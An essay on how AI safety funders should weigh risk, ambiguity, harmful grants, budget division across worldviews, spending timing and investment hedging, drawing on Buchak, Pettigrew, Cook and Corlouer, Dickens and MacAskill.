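In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) considers a donor with $200 to give to two charities. Each $100 adds 2 units of good if the charity's method works and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the first charity's method has a 60% chance of working and the second's has 50%. Giving everything to the first has an expected value of 3.2 units, giving everything to the second 3.0, and splitting the money evenly 3.1. A split can never have a higher expected value than giving everything to the better charity. If the two tie, as grants A and B did, every split has the same expected value.

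The example assumes that returns don't decline and that neither gift affects what the other achieves. Large funders make many grants mainly because returns do decline, but a donor giving $5,000 can ignore the decline.

Shared causes of failure matter when several grants have the same goal. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models has a 20% chance of being sound, and any team using it succeeds half the time if it is. One team then has a 10% chance of success. Adding a second team that uses the same method raises the chance that at least one succeeds to only 15% (0.2 × 0.75), because both fail if the method is unsound. A team with an unrelated method and only a 6% chance of success would be a better second grant, because it would raise the chance to 15.4% (1 − 0.9 × 0.94).

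Spreading money can also help a funder learn, because staff who already make a few grants in an area will notice sooner when its opportunities improve. This is a reason to make small grants in several areas, but the rest of the budget can still go to the best one.

Doubt about one's assumptions is harder to include in an expected value calculation. Grant B is better if the fast scenario has a 70% chance, and grant A is better if it has a 30% chance. A funder who maximises expected value averages the forecasts and funds whichever grant does better under the result. A funder who distrusts the average can instead put 36% of the money into grants like A and 64% into grants like B, which reduces risk by 0.0725 basis points per $1 million under either forecast.

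This hedge works because any forecast that is bad for A is good for B. Buchak shows that if the two grants depended on unrelated unknowns, both could do badly at once, and splitting money between them would not reduce the uncertainty about the probabilities.

### Double or nothing

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Bankman-Fried says he feels strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome with the same expected value. He accepted the bet with some caveats, such as that people would not have settled the second Earth anyway. Cowen asked whether playing it repeatedly would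 gamble humanity out of existence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop.

| Rounds played | Average number of Earths | Chance that any remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1 in 840 |
| 100 | 7.2 | less than 1 in 10²⁹ |

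After 100 rounds, the whole average comes from one outcome with about 10³⁰ Earths, which will almost certainly not happen.

Gamblers who want to avoid this often use the Kelly criterion, which sets each stake to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet at even odds with a 75% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is half the gambler's money. Over ten such bets, someone who stakes everything each time multiplies their money by 58 on average but has a 94% chance of losing it all. Someone who stakes half each time multiplies it by only 9.3 on average, but their median outcome is 6.4 times what they started with.

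*On Kelly and altruism* discusses a Twitter thread which argues that donors should bet more than this. A tenth new car is worth much less than the first, but the world's problems could absorb trillions of dollars, so a donor's millionth dollar does nearly as much good as the first. Even so, the thread's writer would not stake everything, because a donor with no money left can't make later bets. *On Kelly and altruism* replies that how much to risk depends on the donor's share of all the money going to the cause, not on the size of the problem. A donor who provides 0.1% of that money can take large risks, since the other donors will still be there after a loss, but one who provides much of it should be more careful.

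By that standard, Bankman-Fried should have been very careful. He had become the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, which later withdrew its praise of him. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many groups lost grants its charitable fund had promised. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). Risk neutrality doesn't justify fraud, and the customers never agreed to take part in his bets.

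Ordinary grantmaking is not much like this game, because a hundred separate grants don't all fail together. It becomes more like the game when everything depends on one donor's fortune, one theory of AI, or the price of AI shares, on which many new donors' wealth depends.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

People who call themselves risk-averse may mean different things. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates three attitudes:

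- wanting above all to avoid the worst states of the world
- wanting one's own gift to do some good, and not to do harm
- disliking options whose probabilities are unknown.

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, models risk aversion. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gets a weight of 0.81, while a 10% chance of a wonderful future gets only 0.01.

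Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100 and a 10% chance of bringing a wonderful future worth 100, and otherwise leads to an ordinary future worth 0. Three grants cost the same. The first pays for a plan to shut down rogue AI systems and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The second reduces everyday harms such as AI-assisted fraud and adds 1.25 units of value if the future is ordinary. The third funds work on sharing the wealth from AI and raises the chance of the wonderful future from 10% to 11%. All three add 1 unit of expected value.

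| Grant | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Making a difference oneself | Disliking unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown plan | 1 | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Everyday harms | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Sharing wealth | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The second and third columns both use r(p) = p². When the aim is to avoid the worst, the weights apply to the total value of the world. The weighted value is −100 + 0.81 × 100 + 0.01 × 100 = −18 without a grant and −16.19 with the shutdown plan. When the aim is to make a difference, the weights apply only to what the grant adds. The shutdown plan has a 1% chance of adding 100 units, which gives 0.01² × 100 = 0.01. The last column assumes that the first and third grants might shift their probabilities by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and that the funder judges each by its lowest expected value.

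The shutdown plan is therefore the best grant for someone who fears catastrophe and ties for the worst for someone who wants their own gift to matter. Buchak ranks programmes that work as insurance, steady improvement and lottery tickets in the same order. She points out that a person's attitude to risk to the world never by itself puts the steady programme first, because cautious people prefer insurance and risk-seekers prefer lotteries. People who choose the safe grant usually care about something else, such as unknown probabilities or their own record.

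Rethink Priorities applied seven models to two general existential-risk projects. The riskier project has a larger expected effect, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The table gives results for effects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, a score of 4 means at least 10,000, and so on. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Units differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

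| Attitude | Risky project | Cautious project | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding the worst | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with strong dislike of unknown probabilities | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Averting a catastrophe oneself | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| The same, with extra weight on large harms | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Lowering the risk, with mild dislike of unknown probabilities | 3 | 4 | 1 |
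| Lowering the risk, with strong dislike | −5 | 4 | 1 |

The risky project wins only in the first two rows. Bednets beat both projects in the two rows that count a grant as useful only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A donor doesn't have to be extremely cautious to prefer bednets. Someone who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 should reject every existential-risk project in the study, while someone maximizing expected value would need only a 1% chance.

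Many of the inputs are guesses, and the models ignore diminishing returns, so the exact scores matter less than the reason the order changes. The cautious project keeps a high score in every row where lowering the risk counts as an achievement. The risky project's main weakness is its chance of backfiring. Rethink Priorities has since planned to use several decision theories alongside expected value and look for options that do well under most of them.

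### Whose difference counts

Wanting one's own gift to matter, though natural, conflicts with wanting the world to be better. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor who thinks that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the gift between them might lower the donor's chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%, but it hardly reduces the uncertainty in the total good done in the world, because other people's gifts already support both charities.

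They also show that such donors can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to 0.1 lives, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. Together they save four lives for certain if both choose the risky project, but only the equivalent of 3.8 if both choose the safe one. Yet each may prefer the safe project to avoid a 50% chance of personally saving nobody.

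AI safety funders could easily make this mistake. Suppose one of two rival theories of alignment must be right, and two funders each back a different one. Together they are certain to have supported the right theory, so neither should switch to a less useful project just to protect its own record.

Hedging between A and B steadies what the funder's own money achieves, but the world's risk may differ between scenarios. If the fast scenario is by far the most dangerous, a funder who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes has reason to put everything into B, which does the most in that scenario. If other funders already support B heavily, the same funder should choose A. Buchak makes both points about charities in general.

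### If extinction is not the worst outcome

The shutdown plan ranked first for cautious funders because catastrophe was the worst outcome. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) adds a worse one, a billion-year future full of misery. He makes it as bad as the best future is good and gives it a probability of one in a billion, compared with one in a million for the best future.

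A donation to make a long happy future more likely also makes a long miserable one slightly more likely, because both require humanity to survive. In Pettigrew's example, the donation adds three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one, so its expected value is high. But suppose r(p) = p^1.5, which describes someone roughly indifferent between 35 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. A small increase in the probability of the best future then counts only about a thousandth as much as an equal increase in the probability of the worst. The added risk of the miserable future therefore outweighs the added chance of the happy one by more than 300 to one, and the theory recommends hastening a painless extinction.

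Pettigrew thinks this might apply even to funders who aren't risk-averse themselves. He thinks the leader of eight roped climbers should turn back if she knows that three of them would rather do so than risk a terrible fall. By analogy, a funder should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious people its choice affects.

Many people will take the conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong. The abstract of a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, leaves that question open. The argument depends on a one-in-a-billion outcome with an enormous value, so it has all the problems of relying on tiny probabilities. It also treats survival and the quality of the future as inseparable, but a funder can choose work that improves both. For example, preventing a small group from using AI to seize permanent power makes a long, miserable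 future less likely.

### Grants that do harm

Pettigrew also warns that safety researchers who imagine the most devastating uses of AI might produce blueprints for people who want to carry them out. A more common worry is that a grant speeds up AI development. If one more year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by 50 basis points, bringing advanced AI forward by a day would add about 0.14 basis points, nearly ten times what grant A removes.

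A grant can also discredit the field. If a scandal made $1 billion of safety work 1% less effective, it would do as much damage as wasting $10 million. A 2% chance of such a scandal therefore has an expected cost of $200,000, as much as grant A itself costs. The recipient loses at most its own funding and reputation, so the funder has to account for the harm to the rest of the field.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that even successful safety work may do harm. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Likewise, if an AI system is bound to fail eventually, measures that postpone the failure give the system time to become more powerful, which makes the failure worse.

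The argument holds only if failure is very likely and would be much worse if it came later. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100. Safety work that prevents the early failure is still worthwhile if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing the later one too. If the later failure would be only twice as bad, the chance need only exceed 50%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving faster than the danger grows, because it depends on fallible people and gets harder as it approaches perfection. They raise similar doubts about relying on measures that limit the damage. Still, a funder who takes the argument seriously has reason to prefer such measures to quick fixes that keep a dangerous product on sale.

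### The OpenAI grant

The most disputed case is the $30 million, three-year grant that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made to OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory whose backers had announced $1 billion in pledges. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board.

Critics say that a safety funder's $30 million grant to OpenAI helped start the AI race that the funder feared. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, raised billions from Microsoft and released ChatGPT in 2022, after which its rivals hurried to catch up. The grant may also have reassured researchers who were hesitating to join OpenAI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have done the same without the grant, that the amount was trivial compared with Microsoft's investment, and that funders rarely get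 a chance to influence a leading laboratory from the inside.

The size of the grant supports the defenders' case less than it seems to. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy may have provided about a fifth of the donations. Nobody knows whether another donor would have replaced the grant.

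The board seat is just as hard to value. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors used the board's formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and she lost her seat.

A rough calculation shows how both readings can be reasonable. At a funding bar of 0.05 basis points of risk reduction per $1 million, $30 million spent elsewhere would have reduced risk by 1.5 basis points. If the grant brought advanced AI forward by a week, and a year of preparation is worth 50 basis points, it added about one basis point of risk. To break even, the seat had to reduce risk by about 2.5 basis points, equivalent to a 1 in 20 chance of a 50-basis-point reduction. If the grant sped AI up by two months, the seat would have had to reduce risk by about four times as much.

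### Why independent funders make too many harmful grants

Open Philanthropy didn't need anyone else's agreement to fund OpenAI. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a risk of acting alone that they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning people can approve a project, the most optimistic person decides, and that person is often the one who has misjudged the project's value the most.

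Suppose a grant would do 1 unit of harm, and each funder's estimate of its value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each funder then has a 16% chance of thinking the grant is good. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 82% with ten funders and 99% with thirty. This unilateralist's curse resembles the optimizer's curse, in which one funder compares many grants, except that here many funders judge the same grant. It gets worse as more donors join, though less so if they read the same application, because their errors will then partly overlap.

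The ten funders could bring the chance of funding this grant back down to 16% if they all refused any such grant with an estimate below about 1.1 units. A vote is more effective, because if at least six of the ten had to approve, the harmful grant would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

But a vote would also block the unusual ideas that hits-based funders look for. It makes sense to require agreement only when a grant could do serious, irreversible harm, such as by funding the publication of a dangerous technique. For an untested theory, the worst outcome is usually wasted money. Before making a potentially harmful grant, a funder should ask any others who turned it down why they did so, and should be concerned if they feared a specific harm rather than just lacked staff time.

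### Dividing a budget among worldviews

Funders also disagree about what counts as good, and a single funder can be unsure. Some people think future generations matter as much as the present one, while others give priority to people or animals suffering now. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among worldviews, or sets of moral and empirical assumptions, instead of giving it all to the one with the highest expected value. Karnofsky made the case for it at Open Philanthropy in 2016. The staff in charge of each share try to do the most good by that worldview's standards.

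A moral parliament, which Bostrom developed with Toby Ord, divides influence instead of money. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the funder thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain over the whole budget. A simple majority vote would let a view with 51% of the delegates control the whole budget. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates should negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, which gives small groups some bargaining power.

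Suppose a funder with $100 million gives 60% credence to the view that only present health matters and 40% to the view that only the long-term future matters. On the first view, bednets do 10 units of good per $1 million, pandemic prevention does 8 and AI safety does none. On the second, AI safety does 10 units, pandemic prevention does 9 and bednets do none.

| Method | How it spends $100 million | Good by the health view | Good by the future view |
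|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | $60 million on bednets, $40 million on AI safety | 600 | 400 |
| Parliament | $100 million on preventing pandemics | 800 | 900 |
| Expected value, if one future unit is worth 1,000 health units | $100 million on AI safety | 0 | 1,000 |

Both views do better in the parliament than with separate budgets, because their delegates can agree on a second choice that both rate highly. Staff managing separate budgets can get the same result by trading with each other, but they have to look for the trade.

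Critics object that both methods give up expected value arbitrarily. If the funder believes that a future unit is worth 1,000 health units, every dollar it spends on anything except AI safety does less expected good. The shares also depend on how the funder defines the worldviews. If three views each get a third of the money and the funder splits one into two close variants, equal division among the four gives those two variants half. Using credences as shares avoids that problem, but the shares still don't reflect how much is at stake under each view.

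The usual defence of splitting money across moral views is that nobody knows how to compare value between them. A view that puts astronomical value on the future would dominate almost any expected-value comparison, even at a credence of 1%, and many funders don't trust a method that so readily favours the view with the largest numbers. Equalising marginal returns helps only where staff can compare results in a common unit.

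The benefit lost by dividing the budget also depends on how fast returns decline. With constant returns, cutting AI safety funding from $100 million to $40 million loses 60% of its benefit. If returns follow the curve for grant C, ln(1 + x/20), the same cut loses 39%. A funder unsure between moral views can therefore estimate this loss before deciding how much to give each one. The percentage lost will be highest for small donors.

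## Choosing when to spend and what to hold until then

A funder that can't spend all its money well this year can invest the rest and give it away later. The investments may grow, but advanced AI may arrive before the money is spent. Suppose a funder gives the fast scenario a 50% chance and thinks grants will come too late once AI has automated AI research. Money it holds until the end of 2028 has only an even chance of still being useful, so it would have to double in two years, growing by about 41% a year, to do as much good on average as spending it today.

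This calculation treats a dollar as equally productive whenever the funder spends it. In practice, research takes years to build up, and a field can use only so much money in a year.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that allows for both effects. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, a single funder controls all AI safety money. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

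Write M for money, R for the stock of research and I for the stock of influence, with x and y for yearly spending on research and influence. With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs, the yearly changes are

change in M = r × M − x − y,

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R,

change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I.

The growth rate r starts at 20% a year and declines towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research spending produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, partly because the developers a funder knows may fall behind others. The factor c represents competition. A dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and Cook and Corlouer expect it eventually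 to buy 2% as much.

Declining returns are a strong reason to start early. Ignoring the 3% loss, $100 million spent on research in one year produces 100^0.3 = 4 units, while $10 million a year for ten years produces 10 × 10^0.3 = 20 units. If the funder instead saved the $100 million for a decade at 20% a year, it would have $619 million, but spending that in one year would produce only 6.9 units.

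Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S0))),

where S0 is the level that gives a 50% chance and l controls how steeply the chance rises. The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat far below S0, steep around it and nearly flat again far above it. Cook and Corlouer use three versions.

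| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Steepness (l) | Chance after 10 more units of preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 71% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 23% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 6% |

The last step is to multiply the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and add up the results. Each year counts for 2% less than the one before, since some other disaster might make the work irrelevant. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

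### How fast to spend

The next table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The last row contains ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, donors were spending at most 3% a year of the money they had available for AI risk.

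A harder problem is a reason to wait if AGI is decades away, but a reason to spend sooner if AGI is close. When the problem is hard, the first few units of preparedness achieve very little, so a funder with decades to spare does better to let its money grow until it can afford enough preparedness for each further unit to achieve much more. If AGI is likely by 2030, the money doesn't have time to grow, and the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching that level.

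Good timing is also worth more when time is short. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the total by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

Cook and Corlouer also varied how much money the funder starts with.

| Starting money | Chance of success (later success counts for less) | Gain per extra $1 billion since the row above |
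|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.044 | – |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.133 |
| $4 billion (base) | 0.317 | 0.063 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.010 |

Each tenfold increase in money adds more than the one before, first 4.8 percentage points, then 22.5, then 35.1. This is the lower half of the S-shape. The gain per dollar still falls down the table, because preparedness rises much more slowly than spending. So the S-shape is a reason for a poor funder to save, but it doesn't mean a rich funder's dollars do more good than a poor one's.

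The model's estimate of what money can do is optimistic. Adding 10% to the base, or $400 million, raises the chance of success from 0.317 to 0.332. That is 0.375 basis points per $1 million, over seven times the funding bar of 0.05 used to size grant C. However, Cook and Corlouer tell users to describe only worlds in which the outcome is still open. If the outcome is already certain, whether good or bad, in half of all possible worlds, the figure drops to 0.19, but the best schedule stays the same.

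### What has changed since 2022

The $4 billion estimate was out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer started from $32.3 billion held by donors connected with effective altruism, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, and assumed that roughly 15% was for AI. Without his money, the same method gives $2.3 billion. Including his fortune also raised the annual growth rate of donors' money since 2015 from about 7% to about 21%.

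The endowment is now probably far too small. If donors gave AI safety 15% of the roughly $250 billion in charitable pledges around Anthropic's listing, it would receive about $37 billion, close to the last row of the table. Timelines have changed even more. Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline had a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. That was aggressive in October 2022, when the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, but it is now close to the middle of the range under debate.

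Both changes favour faster spending, since a richer funder spends a larger share of its money in this model. The exact percentages are much less reliable. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes estimating each one, and only five on some. A month after publication, he varied nearly all of them at random. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are the safest guide to a minimum spending rate, though they come from few simulations and use the longer AI timelines of 2022.

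If the OpenAI Foundation reserved a tenth of its $167 billion for AI safety, spending 5% of that reserve a year would come to $835 million. Spending 30% would come to $5 billion, about five times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The model leaves out shortages of grantmakers and founders, which could keep a funder from spending that much. It also holds returns constant over time, although grants that start new organisations should let the field use more money later. A very large funder may therefore have to create funding opportunities before it can spend at these rates.

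Cook and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. If universities and AI companies would solve the problem anyway, a funder's timing hardly matters.

### A simpler model with slower spending

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* arrives at lower rates. In his model, donors choose once a decade how much to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed, and the model gives each a lognormal distribution. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before donors have paid for enough research. Otherwise, humanity survives and donors can spend whatever money is left on other good things.

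If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is a century away, the best rate is zero for the first 50 years.

Much of the gap between the two models comes from how they value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, so their funder's only reason to save is to spend on safety later. Dickens's first draft made the same assumption, which under some conditions led donors to spend everything at once. He also assumes that donors can turn any sum into research instantly, so his model has no penalty for rushing to spend late.

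A funder that cares only about AI safety should therefore give more weight to Cook and Corlouer's rates. One that also supports global health, or expects to find excellent uses for money after AGI, has a reason to spend more slowly. In both models, shorter timelines mean faster spending, which is some evidence that this result doesn't depend on the details of either model.

Dickens also modeled people instead of money, where each person can either do research or recruit and train others. He assumed that the field had 1% of the workforce it needed, that training made it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do only training until 2050. If there is an even chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, the same plan would probably leave most trainees without time to contribute.

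### Investing for the worlds where money does most

Even a funder that spends 30% a year has to keep the other 70% somewhere. Let W be the value of its investments at some future date and u the good that a dollar will do then. The expected good is

E(W × u) = E(W) × E(u) + Cov(W, u).

The covariance, Cov(W, u), is positive if the investments tend to be worth more when a dollar does more good. It is the average of (W − E(W)) × (u − E(u)), and multiplying this out gives the formula.

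Suppose $100 in a broad fund will grow to $120 whatever happens, while $100 in AI shares will become $200 if AI advances fast and $40 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Both investments are worth $120 on average. If a dollar does 3 units of good when AI advances fast and 1 unit otherwise, the broad fund produces 120 × 2 = 240 units on average. The AI shares produce

0.5 × 200 × 3 + 0.5 × 40 × 1 = 320 units.

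The extra 80 is the covariance. If a dollar instead did 1 unit of good in the fast world and 3 in the slow one, the AI shares would produce only 160.

Mission-correlated investing means choosing assets that gain value in the worlds where donations do the most good. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2019) gave the first formal model of a version she calls mission hedging, in which a foundation buys extra shares in a company whose activities it opposes. For example, a climate foundation might hold oil shares, which ethical investors usually avoid, so that it has more money if oil companies do well and the climate gets worse.

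The advantage acts like an addition to the investment's yearly return. *When to diversify?* calculates it by multiplying the correlation between the investment's value and the good done per dollar by the volatility of each. If AI shares have a volatility of 25% a year, the good done per dollar of safety funding has a volatility of 15%, and their correlation is 0.3, the addition is about 1.1 percentage points a year. That is worth having, but ordinary differences in return between investments can easily outweigh it.

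Dickens thinks they usually do. In 2022 he examined such a hedge for AI and was 70% confident that safety donors shouldn't move money into it, partly because shares follow their industry's success only loosely. Across industries, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns was about 0.2, and it nearly vanished once he subtracted the movement of the whole market. He also found that a diversified portfolio, bought partly with borrowed money, had a higher expected return at the same level of risk.

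The need for safety money may also vary too little for hedging with AI shares to help much. A bakery with a 10% profit margin, whose only cost is wheat, loses nearly half its profit if the price of wheat rises 5%, so it gains a lot from hedging. If AI progress is 5% faster than expected, a safety grant becomes only slightly more valuable. Buying AI shares might also help the companies grow, though the effect is probably small for large listed ones.

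Dickens allows for exceptions. An investor who can't borrow has more reason to hold AI shares, and so does one who thinks the market underestimates AI. Acting on that belief would have been very profitable. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $40 billion in 2024, according to The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026), and at about 37 times as much when it listed. But a rise that large is weak evidence about future returns at the new price.

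Whether AI shares suit a funder also depends on whether the funder can switch grants as the future becomes clearer. Per dollar, grant A removes as much risk in the stall as grant B does in the fast scenario, and more in the slower one. Shares that boomed only in the fast scenario would be a bad match for a funder who can switch between such grants. They would suit a funder who expects to keep paying for work like B, which removes only a tenth as much risk if AI stalls as it does in the fast scenario.

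### If AI shares crash

Many safety donors already own a lot of AI shares, so they don't have to decide whether to buy them. Stan says independent scrutiny of AI companies has become a "derivative" of those companies' valuations. Alexander Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year in giving depended on two stock market listings, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026).

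Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports much of the field, are also heavily exposed to AI.

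Other warnings come from the market. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing didn't end a weeks-long sell-off in technology shares. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called AI a bubble that same week. Wealth advisers told The News International in August that AI company employees raised the same worry in nearly every meeting and were diversifying.

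Whether a crash in AI shares would hurt AI safety depends on its cause. The forum post *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are most needed if AGI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in that case. It also gives the main counterargument, that a crash would most likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than expected. One of Chen's commenters suggests that losing the money might not matter much, since funding would be worth less if AI were less powerful.

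That reply works for a crash that follows a stall in AI progress, but not if profits collapse while the technology keeps improving. Landymore and Marcus both describe pressure from cheap Chinese models, which could ruin the American companies' margins without making AI any safer. An accident might also lead a government to close a company just when safety work was most urgent. Chen raises the possibility of the US government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor.

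The following example shows how much this matters for a small funder when nearly all the other safety money is in AI shares. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shares lose 80% of their value in two years, and that otherwise they are multiplied by g. Suppose also that the next dollar does half as much good when the field has twice as much money, as it would with logarithmic returns. In half of the crashes AI is still as dangerous as before, so a dollar does five times as much good. In the other half AI has stalled and the danger has fallen by four fifths, which leaves a dollar as useful as it is today. The expected good is then

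0.9/g + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 for a dollar in cash,

0.9 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 for a dollar in AI shares.

AI shares match cash when g is 1.36, meaning they have to grow by 36% if there is no crash. If a dollar always did the same amount of good, 9% would be enough. The shares need to grow more than that because a dollar does more good after a crash, when other donors are poor and cash has kept its value but AI shares have not.

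*When to diversify?* advises most donors in this community to hold assets whose value moves as little as possible with other donors' wealth. It was drafted before FTX collapsed and published afterwards. Someone who expects AI shares to triple could still reasonably hold many of them. But a funder who expects them to do only a little better than the market should sell some, and those whose shares are locked up until next spring can at least plan to. Paying for several years of a project in advance also protects it from a later crash.

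### Saving money to buy AI labour

Cook and Corlouer's model can include a warning period shortly before AGI, when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend quickly. They assume the period lasts about six months, the funder manages to spend only 10% of its money, and doubling research spending in that time adds just 3.5% to the research done. In the model, this warning still raises the chance of success by 36%. A year's warning in which the funder spends 20% raises it by 56%. It is also best for the funder to spend faster before the warning than it would if it expected none.

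William MacAskill thinks money spent late could do far more than these assumptions allow. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion instead of treating AGI as a deadline for spending it. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems are improving AI. MacAskill and Davidson think investments could plausibly grow tenfold to a hundredfold. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, a funder could buy research directly without finding founders and staff.

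Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, extends the argument. They discuss paying for AI labour to work on problems other than AI takeover that could keep humanity from the best futures. A donor who thinks surviving futures differ greatly in value has more reason to save for such work than one who mainly wants to prevent extinction. MacAskill and Taylor also suggest that rich donors consider delegating much of their giving. If a donor waits, their values may change or the money may never reach charity. An irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation would guard against this.

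MacAskill's draft estimate is that a large donor might give away only 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30–50%. Ignoring growth, the donor would spend less than 2% a year over three years under MacAskill's estimate and 11–21% a year under Manifund's. At Cook and Corlouer's rate of 30% a year, the donor would spend about two thirds of the money in that time.

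Manifund's strongest argument for giving now is that other donors will get richer too. If $1 billion is half of all giving this year, a donor who gives that much now has a large effect. If they wait until their $1 billion grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new AI fortunes will also have grown tenfold, and their gift will be 1% of that year's total. With Berger's lower figure of $40 billion a year, it would be only 2.5%.

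A tenfold investment return gains the funder nothing over spending now if each dollar then does a tenth as much good. Saving is worthwhile only if AI labour makes a dollar more productive and the funder can spend it while that labour is useful. If AI labour made each dollar four times as productive, the funder would need more than a 25% chance of spending the money before the useful period ends to do better by saving than by spending now.

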